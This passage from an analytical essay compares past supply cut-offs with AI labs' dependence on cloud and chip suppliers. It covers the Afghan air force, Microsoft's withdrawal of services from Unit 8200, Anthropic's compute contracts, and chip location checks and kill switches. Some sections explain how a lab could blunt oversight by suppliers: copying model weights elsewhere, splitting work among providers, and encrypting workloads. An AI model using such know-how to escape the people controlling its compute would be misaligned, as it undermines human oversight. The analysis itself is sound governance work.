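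The air force initially kept flying about as much as before, with 11,346 hours from April to June against 11,302 in the previous three months, though a quarterly total might not show a drop in June. It did this partly by postponing maintenance. Every type of aircraft was flying at least 25 percent beyond its recommended service intervals. A customer that is losing a war may well postpone maintenance after a cut-off, which will ground more aircraft later.

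The Taliban were advancing at the same time, so the fighting explains some of the decline. Comparing two fleets helps a little to separate the causes. The Black Hawks lost 72 percent of their contractors, and the team that the AC-208 shared with a transport version shrank by 71 percent. The air force had more than enough Afghan mechanics for the AC-208 at every level of qualification, but none for the Black Hawk at the two higher levels. Readiness fell by about half for the Black Hawk and by a third for the AC-208.

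This suggests that a customer's own skills reduce the damage from a cut-off but do not prevent it. The evidence is weak because there were only ten AC-208s, so the fall amounts to about three planes, and because the Black Hawks had also suffered accidents and battle damage.

The Pentagon planned to replace the support that ended with the US withdrawal. *After US Withdrawal, Can Afghan Air Force Keep Planes Flying?* (Losey, 2021) describes a new office in Qatar that would send spare parts through a depot in a third country. Aircraft that needed major repairs would go abroad, as 25 helicopters already had by the end of June. Mechanics would get advice on other repairs by video call. John Sopko, the inspector general, thought the plan could work but would be difficult and very expensive. He also doubted the video calls, because only 30 percent of Afghans had electricity around the clock and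 he did not know how reliable the internet was at the air bases.

Afghan maintainers were among the best substitutes for the departing contractors. Once the contractors began to leave, the Afghans took charge of equipment and supplies and turned up more often for work and classes. The advisory command said this delayed the collapse in aircraft availability it had predicted. The contractors who remained on the Black Hawks also stopped training Afghans and went back to repairing helicopters, which helped that summer but would have left the air force more dependent on contractors later.

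The government fell in August, before the replacement could be tested properly. SIGAR's *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* (2023) quotes Sami Sadat, a former Afghan general, saying that 60 percent of the Black Hawks were out of action "in a matter of months". Sadat has an interest in blaming the Americans, but his figure is close to the official one for June.

The contractors also controlled the computer system that recorded which spare parts, food and ammunition were in the depots. Former Afghan officials told SIGAR that after the contractors left, Afghan staff had almost no way to look this up. Some soldiers may have gone short of supplies that were in the depots.

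The supplier created much of this dependence itself. Afghan mechanics could do most of the work on the Mi-17, and American advisers had expected them to maintain it completely by 2019. The United States moved the air force to the more complex Black Hawk anyway, partly because Russian parts had become hard to get. As a result, the air force would not be able to support itself until 2030 at the earliest. The Afghans therefore had some claim to a proper handover, as did the Saudis whom BAE was slow to train.

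The people hurt were often far from the aircraft. The Taliban had cut many roads, so isolated bases relied on the air force for supplies. As the aircraft stopped flying, soldiers ran out of ammunition or died because nobody could evacuate them.

The government's fall had other causes besides the loss of maintenance. American air strikes dropped from 7,423 in 2019 to 1,631 in 2020, after the United States agreed with the Taliban to leave. SIGAR also blames low morale, corruption and President Ghani's constant replacement of commanders. The Pentagon and the State Department denied SIGAR access to their staff, so it relied heavily on former Afghan officials. The contractors' departure reduced the number of aircraft that could fly, but nobody can say how much it hastened the defeat.

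The earlier cut in air strikes also matters to any supplier hoping to protect civilians by leaving, because a customer that loses an effective weapon may turn to a cruder one. Life became safer in many areas that the Taliban controlled. But in areas the government held or was fighting over, the Taliban attacked more often, and government forces responded with more indiscriminate violence. One farmer said that the police, stuck in their bases, now fired from them a lot.

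### Customers who kept going

Owners of durable machines can sometimes run them for decades without the maker's support. Iran had received 79 American F-14 fighters by its 1979 revolution, after which the United States ended its support. Iran still flew F-14s against Iraq in the 1980s and had some in service forty years after the revolution. It kept them flying by stripping some jets to repair others, making parts at home and buying parts on the black market. In 2007 the Pentagon stopped selling surplus F-14 parts because it feared they would reach Iran. Estimates of how many of the jets could fly at any one time vary widely. The loss of American support was not the only reason for the fleet's early troubles, because the new government had also purged many pilots and technicians.

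Russia's airlines lost the support of Boeing and Airbus in early 2022, when Western governments banned exports of aircraft parts and services after the invasion of Ukraine. The airlines kept flying most of their Western-built jets, using parts from grounded planes and from traders in third countries. Many of the jets were leased from foreign companies, which cancelled the leases, but Russia kept hundreds of the aircraft. Owning a machine gives a supplier little power to stop its use if the customer has it and won't return it.

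Chipmaking is probably more vulnerable to a cut-off, because equipment makers' engineers work inside the plants to keep very delicate machines running. On 7 October 2022 the United States barred Americans from supporting advanced chip production in China without a licence. American equipment makers pulled staff out of Chinese plants within days. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits onto chips, told its American employees to stop serving Chinese customers.

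Less than a year later, Huawei released a phone with an advanced chip made by SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer. The rules did not stop advanced production, but they may have limited it, since SMIC might have made better chips, or more of them, with full support. The rules also left gaps, because ASML could still send non-American engineers.

### What Microsoft could see of Unit 8200

The best-known cut-off by a cloud provider involves Microsoft and Unit 8200, the Israeli military's main unit for intercepting communications. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, *+972 Magazine* and the Hebrew outlet Local Call reported that the unit was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud, to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls from across Gaza and the West Bank. Berger (2025) explains in *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* that the unit turned to Microsoft because its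 own computers could not store so much. According to a later Guardian report, carried by the Irish Examiner as *Microsoft blocks Israel's use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, people inside the unit summed up their ambition as "A million calls an hour".

Microsoft had already investigated its work for the Israeli military once. In May, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had interviewed dozens of employees, examined documents and found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza or had broken its terms of service. It added that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the Israeli Defence Ministry did on other companies' clouds.

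The review missed the recordings, which were reportedly on Microsoft's own servers, for a different reason. The company's rule was not to open a customer's files in such an investigation. After the August reports, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to look again but kept to the rule, so the new review used only Microsoft's own business records, such as financial statements, emails and internal messages. These supported parts of the Guardian's account, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, wrote in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the Guardian's sources had information the company could not get because of its promises to customers.

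Many of those business records presumably existed in May, but by August journalists had told Microsoft which unit, country and kind of data to look for. So a cloud provider can learn a good deal about a customer without reading its files, but it may need someone else to tell it where to look.

Microsoft also depends on its own staff to pass on what they know. The head of Unit 8200 met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in 2021, and the Guardian reported that the company then worked with the unit to move intelligence material to Azure. Microsoft has said that Nadella did not know the material included intercepted calls. In *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry* (2026), Davies and Abraham write that several employees on these projects had served in Unit 8200 or were still reservists in it. The inquiry examined whether some staff in Israel had felt torn between the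 company and the military. If they did, the people who knew most about the customer were the least inclined to report what they knew. By Lepora and Goodin's standard, a supplier answers for what it could and should have known, so Microsoft can't rely much on having found nothing the first time.

### The cut-off and the fifty days before it

On 25 September 2025 Smith told employees that Microsoft had "ceased and disabled" certain subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services. EFF complains that the company has never said exactly which ones. Microsoft kept supplying the ministry with other services and helping to protect Israel's networks from attack. Hossam Nasr, a former employee who had campaigned against the contracts, called the decision an unprecedented win but far too limited, according to SC Media's *Microsoft cuts services to Israeli military unit*.

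By then the unit had probably moved the recordings. Sources told the Guardian that it had stored as much as 8,000 terabytes of them in a Dutch data centre, and that it transferred them out of the country within days of the August report. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the newspaper's questions.

Israeli officials similarly said that Unit 8200 had backed up its data before Microsoft acted and lost nothing, as Fabian reported in *IDF blocked from some Microsoft services after storing surveillance data*. Berger quotes officials as saying there was "no damage to the operational capabilities" of the military. The Defence Ministry said it had acted "to ensure there would be no harm", according to All Israel News' *IDF says it preempted Microsoft ban on Intelligence unit's cloud access*.

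The officials had every reason to play down the loss, but the Guardian's sources had no such reason and also described a quick transfer. The timing is plausible. Over a connection of 100 gigabits per second, which is fast but not unusual between large data centres, 8,000 terabytes would take about a week to copy:

8,000 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits ÷ 10¹¹ bits per second = 640,000 seconds, or 7.4 days

The unit had 50 days between the first report and Microsoft's announcement. A connection of 15 gigabits per second would have been enough.

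A backup of the recordings does not replace the cloud service that made them useful. Israel Hayom's *Microsoft cuts Unit 8200 off its cloud and AI services* (2025) points out that Azure also processed data in real time and offered advanced models for finding patterns and identifying targets. Analysts expected the unit to work less efficiently for a while, including in the analysis it used to prepare strikes in Gaza, but did not expect the move to paralyse it. That seems more believable than no damage at all, because engineers would have had to rebuild their tools on another cloud, which takes longer than copying files. It is unknown how much surveillance the cut-off prevented in the meantime.

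Microsoft might have achieved more by suspending the services on the day the Guardian published its report, but it would have been acting on a newspaper's allegations before checking its own records or hearing from the customer. Microsoft says it gave the ministry a chance to show that its use of the disabled services followed the rules. This is fair to a customer that may be innocent, but it also gives a guilty one time to prepare. One compromise would be to stop the suspect processing at once and let the customer keep its data until the review ends.

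Microsoft stopped contributing to this part of the surveillance, even if it carried on elsewhere. That matters to anyone who thinks helpers are responsible for their own contribution, but it may have changed very little for the Palestinians whose calls were stored.

### After the cut-off

The episode affected more than one unit's subscriptions. In December 2025 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties asked Ireland's data protection regulator to investigate Microsoft, alleging that its handling of the recordings had facilitated war crimes, as the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre noted in *Data protection complaint filed against Microsoft in Ireland*. In May 2026 the head of Microsoft's Israeli business left. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* linked the departure to an internal investigation into whether the branch had been open with headquarters about the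 ministry's use of Microsoft's systems.

Globes also reported estimates that Israeli defence units had moved a significant part of their cloud work to Amazon and Google in recent months, leaving Microsoft mainly with simple products such as desktop software. Microsoft's contract with the ministry is up for renewal at the end of 2026, and both sides reportedly want to continue on a smaller scale. If these estimates are right, other providers took over a large amount of work in well under a year, including work that Microsoft had never tried to stop. A partial cut-off can lead the customer to leave altogether, because it no longer trusts the supplier with the rest.

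In June 2026 Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* closed the inquiry with its findings unchanged. The company had already opened a channel for employees to report misuse anonymously. It now promised closer checks before it signs national-security contracts, and further reviews when a project grows or events change the risk. The UN's Guiding Principles already called for such reviews. They might have led Microsoft to look harder at Unit 8200 when the war in Gaza began, almost two years earlier than it did.

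### Nimbus and a promise not to stop

Amazon and Google hold Project Nimbus, a joint contract with Israel that The Seattle Times (2026) values at $1.2 billion. Microsoft lost the competition for it in 2021. The winners agreed to build data centres in Israel, which keeps government data away from foreign regulators, a protection that Microsoft's storage in the Netherlands lacked.

Globes writes that the Nimbus agreements are believed to make it difficult for Google and Amazon to cancel on their own. In October 2025, the Guardian and its partners reported that the contract forbids the companies from suspending or restricting Israel's access, even if Israel breaks their terms of service. Both companies denied evading any legal obligations. Google has long said that Nimbus covers ordinary government work under its usual terms and is not aimed at highly sensitive or classified military work.

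Google's statement and the reported clause could both be accurate. Israel may have agreed to Google's terms, and Google may have agreed not to cut Israel off for breaking them. Terms that can't be enforced by suspension are much weaker, because the threat of suspension is the main reason large customers take a supplier's terms seriously.

EFF asks why Amazon and Google can't cut off services as Microsoft did. If the reports are right, it is partly because they signed away the legal right to do so. They could still physically switch off the servers, but they would be breaking a contract and might have to pay heavily. As with other suppliers that give up control, this is a poor excuse if they knew Israel wanted protection against exactly this kind of objection. It is a better one if Israel mainly feared losing its tax or hospital systems to a foreign boycott.

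The clause may also limit what Microsoft's decision achieved. When one supplier stops, the work may go to suppliers that have promised not to, and the next objection will have less effect. Berger similarly expects that if providers often cut off security agencies, the agencies may stop relying on private companies, especially foreign ones. Other customers would presumably demand a clause like the one in Nimbus. Cutting off a customer may therefore have the most effect the first time a cloud provider does it.

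### What kind of cut-off gets into the record?

Set side by side, the cases differ most in how much the customer could keep running by itself.

| Customer | How soon capability fell | How far | Who filled the gap | Who else was hurt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afghan air force, 2021 | About a month | Black Hawk readiness halved | Afghan crews, remaining contractors, workshops abroad | Soldiers who needed supplies or evacuation |
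| Iran's F-14s, from 1979 | Unclear, because of the purges | Some still flew decades later | Stripped jets, home-made and smuggled parts | Possibly aircrews, if repairs were poor |
| Russian airlines, from 2022 | Gradually | Most jets kept flying | Stripped jets and traders in third countries | Foreign owners of the jets |
| Chinese chip plants, from 2022 | Engineers left within days | Advanced production continued | Local engineers and foreigners who were not American | American staff and equipment makers |
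| Unit 8200, 2025 | At once for the disabled services | Probably a temporary loss of efficiency | Reportedly Amazon's cloud | No known third parties |

None of these customers immediately got an equally good replacement, so the claim that someone else would provide the support is usually too strong, at least for the first weeks. But only the Afghan air force suffered a loss that looks decisive, and it was short of skilled mechanics while losing a war. Customers with money, skilled staff or some warning mostly found a way to continue, at higher cost and often with worse results.

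These cases are a poor guide to the average effect of withdrawing support, because suppliers don't withdraw at random. Governments order cut-offs when a war or revolution has begun, which does damage of its own. The Afghan case therefore probably exaggerates the harm done by losing maintenance. The Microsoft case probably understates the harm, because the customer had seven weeks' warning from press coverage and a surprise cut-off would have hurt more.

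Companies also tend to withdraw support where they have the least to lose. Microsoft disabled some services for one unit but kept its wider business with the ministry. This doesn't show how much a provider could achieve by ending all its services at once, or how well the customer would cope.

An accidental failure would provide cleaner evidence. If a data centre burns down or a parts factory floods, the customer has no warning and did nothing to cause the interruption. The time its work takes to recover would show how quickly it can replace the supplier. This evidence would still be imperfect, because other suppliers are more willing to help the victim of a fire than a customer that has just been cut off for spying on civilians.

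The record also has a larger gap, because the public may never hear about threats that worked. If a supplier threatens to leave and the customer changes its behaviour, no cut-off follows. The customers who are cut off are mostly those who did not change after a threat or were never threatened. Counting only them understates suppliers' power to stop support, because it leaves out the customers who changed to avoid a cut-off.

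## What do AI labs need from cloud and chip suppliers month by month?

Anthropic spent 58 percent of its revenue on compute in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026). *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) puts the company's future commitments at about $895.4 billion, mostly for compute and infrastructure. An amended prospectus eight days later raised the total to $900.9 billion, with $70.7 billion due by the end of September 2027 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026).

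These totals roughly indicate how much compute Anthropic expects to need. How well it would cope with losing a supplier depends on what that supplier provides, because a lab can go years without some kinds of support but not even an hour without others.

### What stops and what wears out

Rented capacity stops as soon as the supplier withdraws it. The lab's own engineers can't do anything to slow the loss, whereas Afghan mechanics did slow it when their contractors left.

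A lab that owns its chips has much longer. Meta published unusually detailed figures on hardware failures in its 2024 report on the Llama 3 models. During 54 days of training on 16,384 NVIDIA chips, the job stopped unexpectedly 419 times, and faulty chips or chip memory caused roughly 200 of the stops. Suppose each of those 200 faults had killed a chip and nobody had replaced any of them. The share of chips lost in a year would be:

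(200 ÷ 16,384) × (365 ÷ 54) ≈ 8 percent

At that rate, about 65 percent of the chips would still work after five years. The loss would probably be smaller at first, since many faulty chips recover after a restart, but pumps and power supplies fail too, and old equipment may fail more often. The decline would still be much slower than that of the Black Hawks, which lost half their readiness in about a month. The lab would probably fall behind rivals with newer chips long before its own wore out.

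Meta's staff also needed little help to keep the job running. It stopped almost eight times a day, but software restarted it nearly every time, and only three stops required significant manual work. A less skilled owner would presumably have needed more help from the chip maker.

Chips still work without further firmware and driver updates. A lab runs into trouble only when it wants something new, because a new generation of chips needs new drivers. Unfixed security holes also matter a great deal, because a lab's most valuable possession is its model weights, which somebody could steal. One exception to this slow decline is NVIDIA's software for sharing one chip among several virtual machines, which slows the chip down if it can't obtain a licence.

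Training a large model also depends on the network, because thousands of chips must exchange results many times a second. Software on the site routes data between them and around broken links. An owner can run this software without help from its maker, which for much of this equipment is again NVIDIA. Faulty switches and cables caused 35 of the interruptions to Meta's training over the 54 days, and an owner with spares could fix most such faults. Doubling the size of the cluster without the maker's equipment and advice would be much harder. In a rented data centre, the provider usually runs the network, so a lab that loses access to the chips loses the network too.

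If a supplier's engineers make a lab's training program run faster, it will still run faster after they leave, but the lab loses their help with the next program or the next type of chip. This loss is smaller for a lab that already works with several types of chip. Forlini reports that Anthropic took years to build software that spreads its work across chips from Amazon, Google, NVIDIA and AMD.

### Training, running and keeping a model

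A cut-off affects a lab's activities differently.

| Support that ends | Training a new model | Running a model for users | Keeping a finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rented capacity | Stops until the lab finds other chips | Stops | Survives if the lab has a copy elsewhere |
| Replacement chips | Slows over years | Slows over years | Unaffected |
| Firmware and drivers | Continues on existing chips | Continues, with more security holes | Survives, but may be easier to steal |
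| Networking support | Continues until parts fail or the cluster has to grow | Less affected, since each copy needs few chips | Unaffected |
| Engineers | New programs run less efficiently | New models may cost more to run | Unaffected |

A finished model is a file of numbers, called *weights*. DeepSeek-V3, a large model that the Chinese lab DeepSeek released for public download, takes up about 700 gigabytes. A connection that would need a week to transfer the recordings Unit 8200 stored with Microsoft could copy the model in about a minute. Once a copy exists elsewhere, the cloud provider can't control the finished model. A bomb's supplier likewise can't control it after delivery, but a model's owner can also copy the model for almost nothing.

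But the owner needs chips to use the model. One copy of DeepSeek-V3 can run on one or two servers, while a service with millions of users needs many thousands. Losing nearly all its capacity would ruin a lab's business, but the lab could still run a few copies. The loss would barely hinder a wrong that needs only a few copies, such as using the model to plan one cyberattack.

Labs regularly save their training progress in files called checkpoints, so an interruption doesn't erase all of it. A lab with a copy of the latest checkpoint could resume on another provider's chips, though it might first have to adapt its code. With only half as many chips, the rest of the run would take about twice as long.

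Anthropic seems to use much more compute for research and training than for serving customers. Kahn reports that in the first half of 2026 it spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for developing future models. These figures may not be exactly comparable. Their sum of $12.1 billion also looks high, because Forlini puts all compute spending at $5.6 billion for the second quarter, and the company was smaller in the first. But even if the true research figure were half what Kahn reports, research would account for two-thirds of the combined spending.

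This means Anthropic could lose a large part of its compute without its customers noticing much. It would presumably move chips from research to serving customers, because they bring in the money, much as an air force short of jets would cancel training flights before combat missions. A partial cut-off would therefore probably delay a lab's future models more than it reduced the use of existing ones. A supplier worried about what a lab's current model was doing would have to withdraw a great deal of capacity to have much effect.

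### Who can leave, and when?

Anthropic's prospectus and its suppliers' filings describe many of its contracts. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives the minimum payments to the three big cloud providers. The other amounts come from Forlini and from *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026). *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes several of the financial ties.

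| Supplier | What Anthropic has agreed to pay | Other ties to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | Investor that can make $30 billion of funding depend on revenue targets |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | Investor, with its stake capped at 12 percent |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | Investor |
| Broadcom, a chip company | $161.2 billion in leases | Lends up to $42 billion towards the chip rent |
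| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Develops competing models |

SpaceX has the clearest right to leave. It must give 90 days' notice, so it could withdraw its capacity by early April 2027 under one agreement and by the end of May under the other. Once SpaceX is free to give notice, it can do so at any time, so each month that it doesn't is in effect a small renewal.

The original agreement would have let SpaceX leave sooner. In May 2026 Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said the company had asked for the short term. He promised "a reasonable off-ramp" but warned that SpaceX might need the compute back, according to Reuters' *Musk says SpaceX agreed only six month Colossus AI lease to Anthropic*. SpaceX's prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), disclosed that the company was also training its own model, Grok 5, in one of the data centres it rented to Anthropic. A supplier like this could end its support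 for reasons unrelated to what its customer is doing.

Losing SpaceX as a supplier would hurt Anthropic. At full delivery, which Anthropic expected in December, it would pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month. In the third quarter, it spent about $3.3 billion a month on all its compute and infrastructure. This comparison overstates SpaceX's share of Anthropic's computing power because, according to Anthropic, compute under short-term commitments costs significantly more than compute under multi-year deals.

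Replacement capacity might not arrive in time. Cape Fear Advisors found that about $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments can be terminated or depend on conditions, such as a supplier getting finance or a permit. Anthropic expects to pay only $4.3 billion of that by September 2027, so most of this capacity would come too late to fill a gap that opened in the spring. One $34.9 billion commitment ends if the supplier, Lambda, can't secure a lease for its building.

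It is harder to tell when a supplier could *suspend* service without notice, because Anthropic blacked out large parts of the commercial agreements it filed. Amazon's standard cloud agreement lets it suspend customers immediately if their use creates a security risk or could expose Amazon to liability, but a customer that has promised at least $110 billion has probably negotiated its own terms. Outsiders also can't see every relationship. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, counted eighteen ties between Anthropic and its partners, only four of which both sides named in their filings. Anthropic's prospectus did not name Akamai, to which the company had committed about $11.6 billion.

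Other labs have similar ties. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft, which owned about 27 percent of OpenAI. That month AMD gave OpenAI the right to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares, in stages tied partly to how many AMD chips OpenAI installed. Google, by contrast, trains its Gemini models in its own data centres on chips it designed. No outside cloud provider can switch those off, though Google still needs other companies to make the chips.

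### Why stopping costs both sides

Minimum payments make it expensive for a lab to leave. Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft a combined minimum of $276.2 billion, whether or not it uses the capacity. If it stopped using Microsoft, it would still owe Microsoft the minimum and would also have to pay a replacement. Kahn notes that many of Anthropic's own customers can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice, so Anthropic could be left paying for capacity its customers no longer use.

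Stopping costs suppliers money too, because Anthropic pays as they deliver. A provider that withheld capacity without a right to do so might also owe damages. Global Data Center Hub points out that the tenant's promise to pay lets owners finance their buildings. A provider that had borrowed to build its data centre would still have to repay its lenders if it drove away its largest tenant.

Broadcom has tied itself to Anthropic especially closely. Instead of cash, it will accept up to $42 billion in notes, which are promises to pay later, for the quarterly rent on chips. The notes normally carry 9 percent interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt every quarter. If it left a $1 billion note unpaid for five years, it would owe about $1.56 billion:

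$1 billion × (1 + 0.09 ÷ 4)²⁰ ≈ $1.56 billion

Broadcom therefore needs Anthropic to stay in business long enough to repay it. Taking back the chips would weaken a company that might by then owe Broadcom tens of billions of dollars.

Shares have a similar effect. Amazon recorded a gain of $16.8 billion on its Anthropic investment in the first quarter of 2026, and could lose much of that if it damaged the company. Lockheed earned bonuses when more F-35s were ready to fly, but it had no ownership stake in its customer. But these shares give suppliers little formal say. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of shares without votes, held mainly by "strategic business partners". A supplier that wanted Anthropic to change its behaviour would have to rely mostly on its contracts, or on the lab's need for more compute and money.

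Suppliers lose less by dropping a customer when compute is scarce, because they can more easily sell the capacity to someone else. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that SpaceX told the US financial regulator in June 2026 that Anthropic's capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" if the agreements ended. SpaceX had a reason to play down its dependence, since a company has to file any contract on which its business substantially depends. Its largest customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, later provided 34.5 percent of its third-quarter revenue. But SpaceX's claim that it could easily redeploy the capacity is plausible while compute is scarce. The shortage would also make it hard for Anthropic to replace SpaceX. This gives suppliers leverage, some of which they will lose if compute becomes plentiful.

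### What NVIDIA did for DeepSeek

The best-known dispute about a chip maker's engineering help concerns DeepSeek. In January 2026 the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2026) published a letter from its chairman, John Moolenaar, to the commerce secretary. Citing documents NVIDIA had given the committee, Moolenaar alleged that the company's engineers had helped DeepSeek train near-frontier models on H800 chips. NVIDIA had made the H800 less capable so that it could legally sell the chip to China, which it could do until the United States tightened its export rules in October 2023.

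Moolenaar wrote that NVIDIA's staff helped DeepSeek train more efficiently through an "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware". He also quoted an internal NVIDIA report that DeepSeek-V3 needed "only 2.788M H800 GPU hours for its full training" and said this was less than American developers typically need. The run would have taken about 57 days on the 2,048 chips that DeepSeek says it used.

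Both quotations are weak evidence of what NVIDIA's engineers did. The same words appear in the technical report DeepSeek published in December 2024, where DeepSeek calls the design "our optimized co-design". NVIDIA employees may have copied a customer's public claim into an internal report. DeepSeek also said that the 2.788 million hours covered only the official training run, not earlier research and experiments.

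NVIDIA may still have helped a lot. Moolenaar described extensive technical support, and NVIDIA proposed packaging DeepSeek's model as a product that NVIDIA's business customers could easily install. The benefit to DeepSeek depends on how much time the engineers saved. If the training run would have needed a quarter more chip-hours without them, it would have taken 71 days instead of 57, and DeepSeek would have got its model two weeks later. The delay would have been somewhat longer if the engineers also shortened DeepSeek's experiments.

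The committee itself said that DeepSeek had at the time appeared to be "exactly what it claimed: a civilian AI research lab". It was on no American blacklist, and nothing in the public record identified it as a military contractor. NVIDIA treated it as an ordinary customer entitled to standard technical support. The committee relied on later reports that the Chinese army was using DeepSeek's models, including in military hospitals and to plan mobilisation for war. It also cited reports that Chinese police were building the models into surveillance systems.

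NVIDIA replied that China's military had more than enough Chinese chips and that depending on American technology would make no sense for it. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, had made a similar argument on CNN in July 2025, saying that a military couldn't rely on technology its rival might restrict at any time. The argument is reasonable for rented capacity or products that need constant updates, but less convincing for a chip that works for years after delivery. It doesn't apply to DeepSeek's models, which the Chinese army, like anyone else, can download and run without further help from DeepSeek or NVIDIA.

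The letter is a political document in which Moolenaar argued for stricter limits on chip exports to China, quoting short passages from records that the public can't read in full. He didn't make clear whether NVIDIA was still helping DeepSeek when reports of military use began to appear in 2025. That matters more than anything else in the letter for judging NVIDIA as a continuing supplier, because engineers who helped a civilian lab in 2024 would be in a very different position from engineers who were still helping in late 2025 and knew that the army was using the lab's models.

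### What a cloud provider can see

NVIDIA's engineers worked with DeepSeek on its problems, whereas a cloud provider usually learns about a customer from the provider's own machines. In 2023 Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that cloud providers identify customers who buy enough compute to train the most advanced models, much as banks identify their customers, and report high-risk cases to the government. In 2024 Heim and colleagues looked more closely at what providers could learn from billing records and basic technical data.

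The DeepSeek figures show how far billing records can go. Suppose a cloud provider had rented out the H800s. Each can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at a common level of precision, but real training runs achieve only part of a chip's top speed. If the provider assumed between 20 and 50 percent, it would estimate:

2.788 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 10¹⁵ × (0.2 to 0.5) ≈ 2 to 5 × 10²⁴ operations

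DeepSeek's published description of the model implies that training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is inside that range. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. So a provider could have worked out that this run was probably below the threshold without reading any of DeepSeek's files, but not whether the model would refuse to help with a cyberattack or who would use it.

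Providers can also often tell whether a customer is training a model or serving users. In a traditional training run, thousands of chips work in step for weeks and exchange a lot of data with each other. Serving users produces more traffic with the outside world, and demand rises and falls during the day. Newer methods have probably made the two harder to distinguish. In reinforcement learning, a model produces huge numbers of answers and then learns from the good ones, so much of the training looks like ordinary use.

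A lab can also split its work among suppliers. Anthropic uses at least four large ones, and each sees only the part that runs on its own machines. Encryption that protects data even while a chip is processing it can hide more of the work from them. But a lab that needs billions of dollars' worth of chips must usually reserve them well in advance, so its main suppliers will know roughly how much compute it plans to use.

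The lab itself knows much more about misuse than its suppliers do. Anthropic estimated in its prospectus that customers who had violated its usage policy accounted for 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $2 billion. Many of these violations may be minor, and a customer's violation doesn't necessarily mean the lab did anything wrong. Amazon and Google probably could not have worked out this figure from power use and billing records, but anyone can read it in the prospectus. A provider may learn the most important facts about a customer from outside its own systems, as with Microsoft and Unit 8200.

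### Could a chip maker switch off its chips?

A chip maker can't simply take back a chip it has sold, whereas a cloud provider can cut off a customer's access to its chips. Some American politicians have wanted to give chip makers or the government part of that power. In May 2025 members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location before they are exported. Bill Foster, a congressman and physicist, also wanted chips that would not start up without a valid export licence.

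One way to check a chip's location is to send it a coded question from a known place and time the reply. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre. If an answer comes back within 10 milliseconds, and only that chip could have given it, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away:

200 km per millisecond × 10 milliseconds ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

A slow reply proves little, since the network may be busy. A location check also can't show who is using the chip, because a customer can use chips in another country over the internet. DeepSeek says it trained V3 on H800s, which NVIDIA had sold legally in China, so a check would not have flagged their location.

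In an August 2025 statement, NVIDIA strongly objected to a remote off switch. It said its chips had no backdoors or kill switches and should not have them, because hackers or hostile governments could find and use them. A week earlier, China's internet regulator had summoned the company to explain whether its H20 chip contained such features. NVIDIA has a commercial interest in this position, since foreign customers might avoid chips that the United States could disable. But its security argument is still good, because a flaw in a shared off switch could let one attacker stop hospitals, banks and AI labs in many countries at once.

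In December 2025 NVIDIA described optional software that lets data-centre operators monitor their chips, including where they are. NVIDIA said it could not use the software to control or disable the chips. The software helps honest owners look after their equipment, but smugglers can choose not to install it.

The Commerce Department's January 2026 export rule for the H200, a more powerful NVIDIA chip, relied on promises. Buyers could not give military users in China remote access to the chip, and exporters had to certify that it would not serve such users. Moolenaar doubted that any company could know this, and asked the department for guidance on measures that would reliably prevent the Chinese military from using the chips. Neither of his two recommendations explicitly called for a remote off switch.

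A chip maker might try to disable chips through a firmware update, but an owner who suspected this could refuse to install it. The maker can withhold repairs, updates and future chips, but chips it has already delivered will keep working unless it built in a lock before the sale.

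## Do continuing suppliers of AI labs bear more responsibility than one-off sellers?

A cloud provider and a chip seller may have supplied a lab with equal amounts of compute, but only the provider still has to decide whether to continue. The argument that this makes the provider more responsible has five premises:

1. The supplier is still contributing to what the lab does.
2. It knows more about the lab than it did at the first sale.
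3. It can stop or cut back at a tolerable cost.
4. The lab is doing something wrong or recklessly risky.
5. A supplier that knowingly goes on contributing to a wrong, when it could stop at a tolerable cost, deserves blame for what it adds.

If all five are true, the provider deserves blame for whatever it has supplied since it learned of the wrong. A one-off seller that had the same information when it sold the same chips has supplied nothing since. The seller may deserve blame for the sale, as the provider may for its first contract.

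Premise 5 fits Lepora and Goodin's account of complicity, under which suppliers are responsible for what they knowingly and freely contribute. People will argue most about premise 4. A lab is reckless if it knowingly takes a serious risk with other people's lives or property without good reason. A lab that finds a dangerous fault while testing a model is not reckless, since tests are meant to find faults. It may be reckless if it releases the model anyway, or trains a stronger one without trying to fix the fault.

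### Testing the argument on three kinds of supplier

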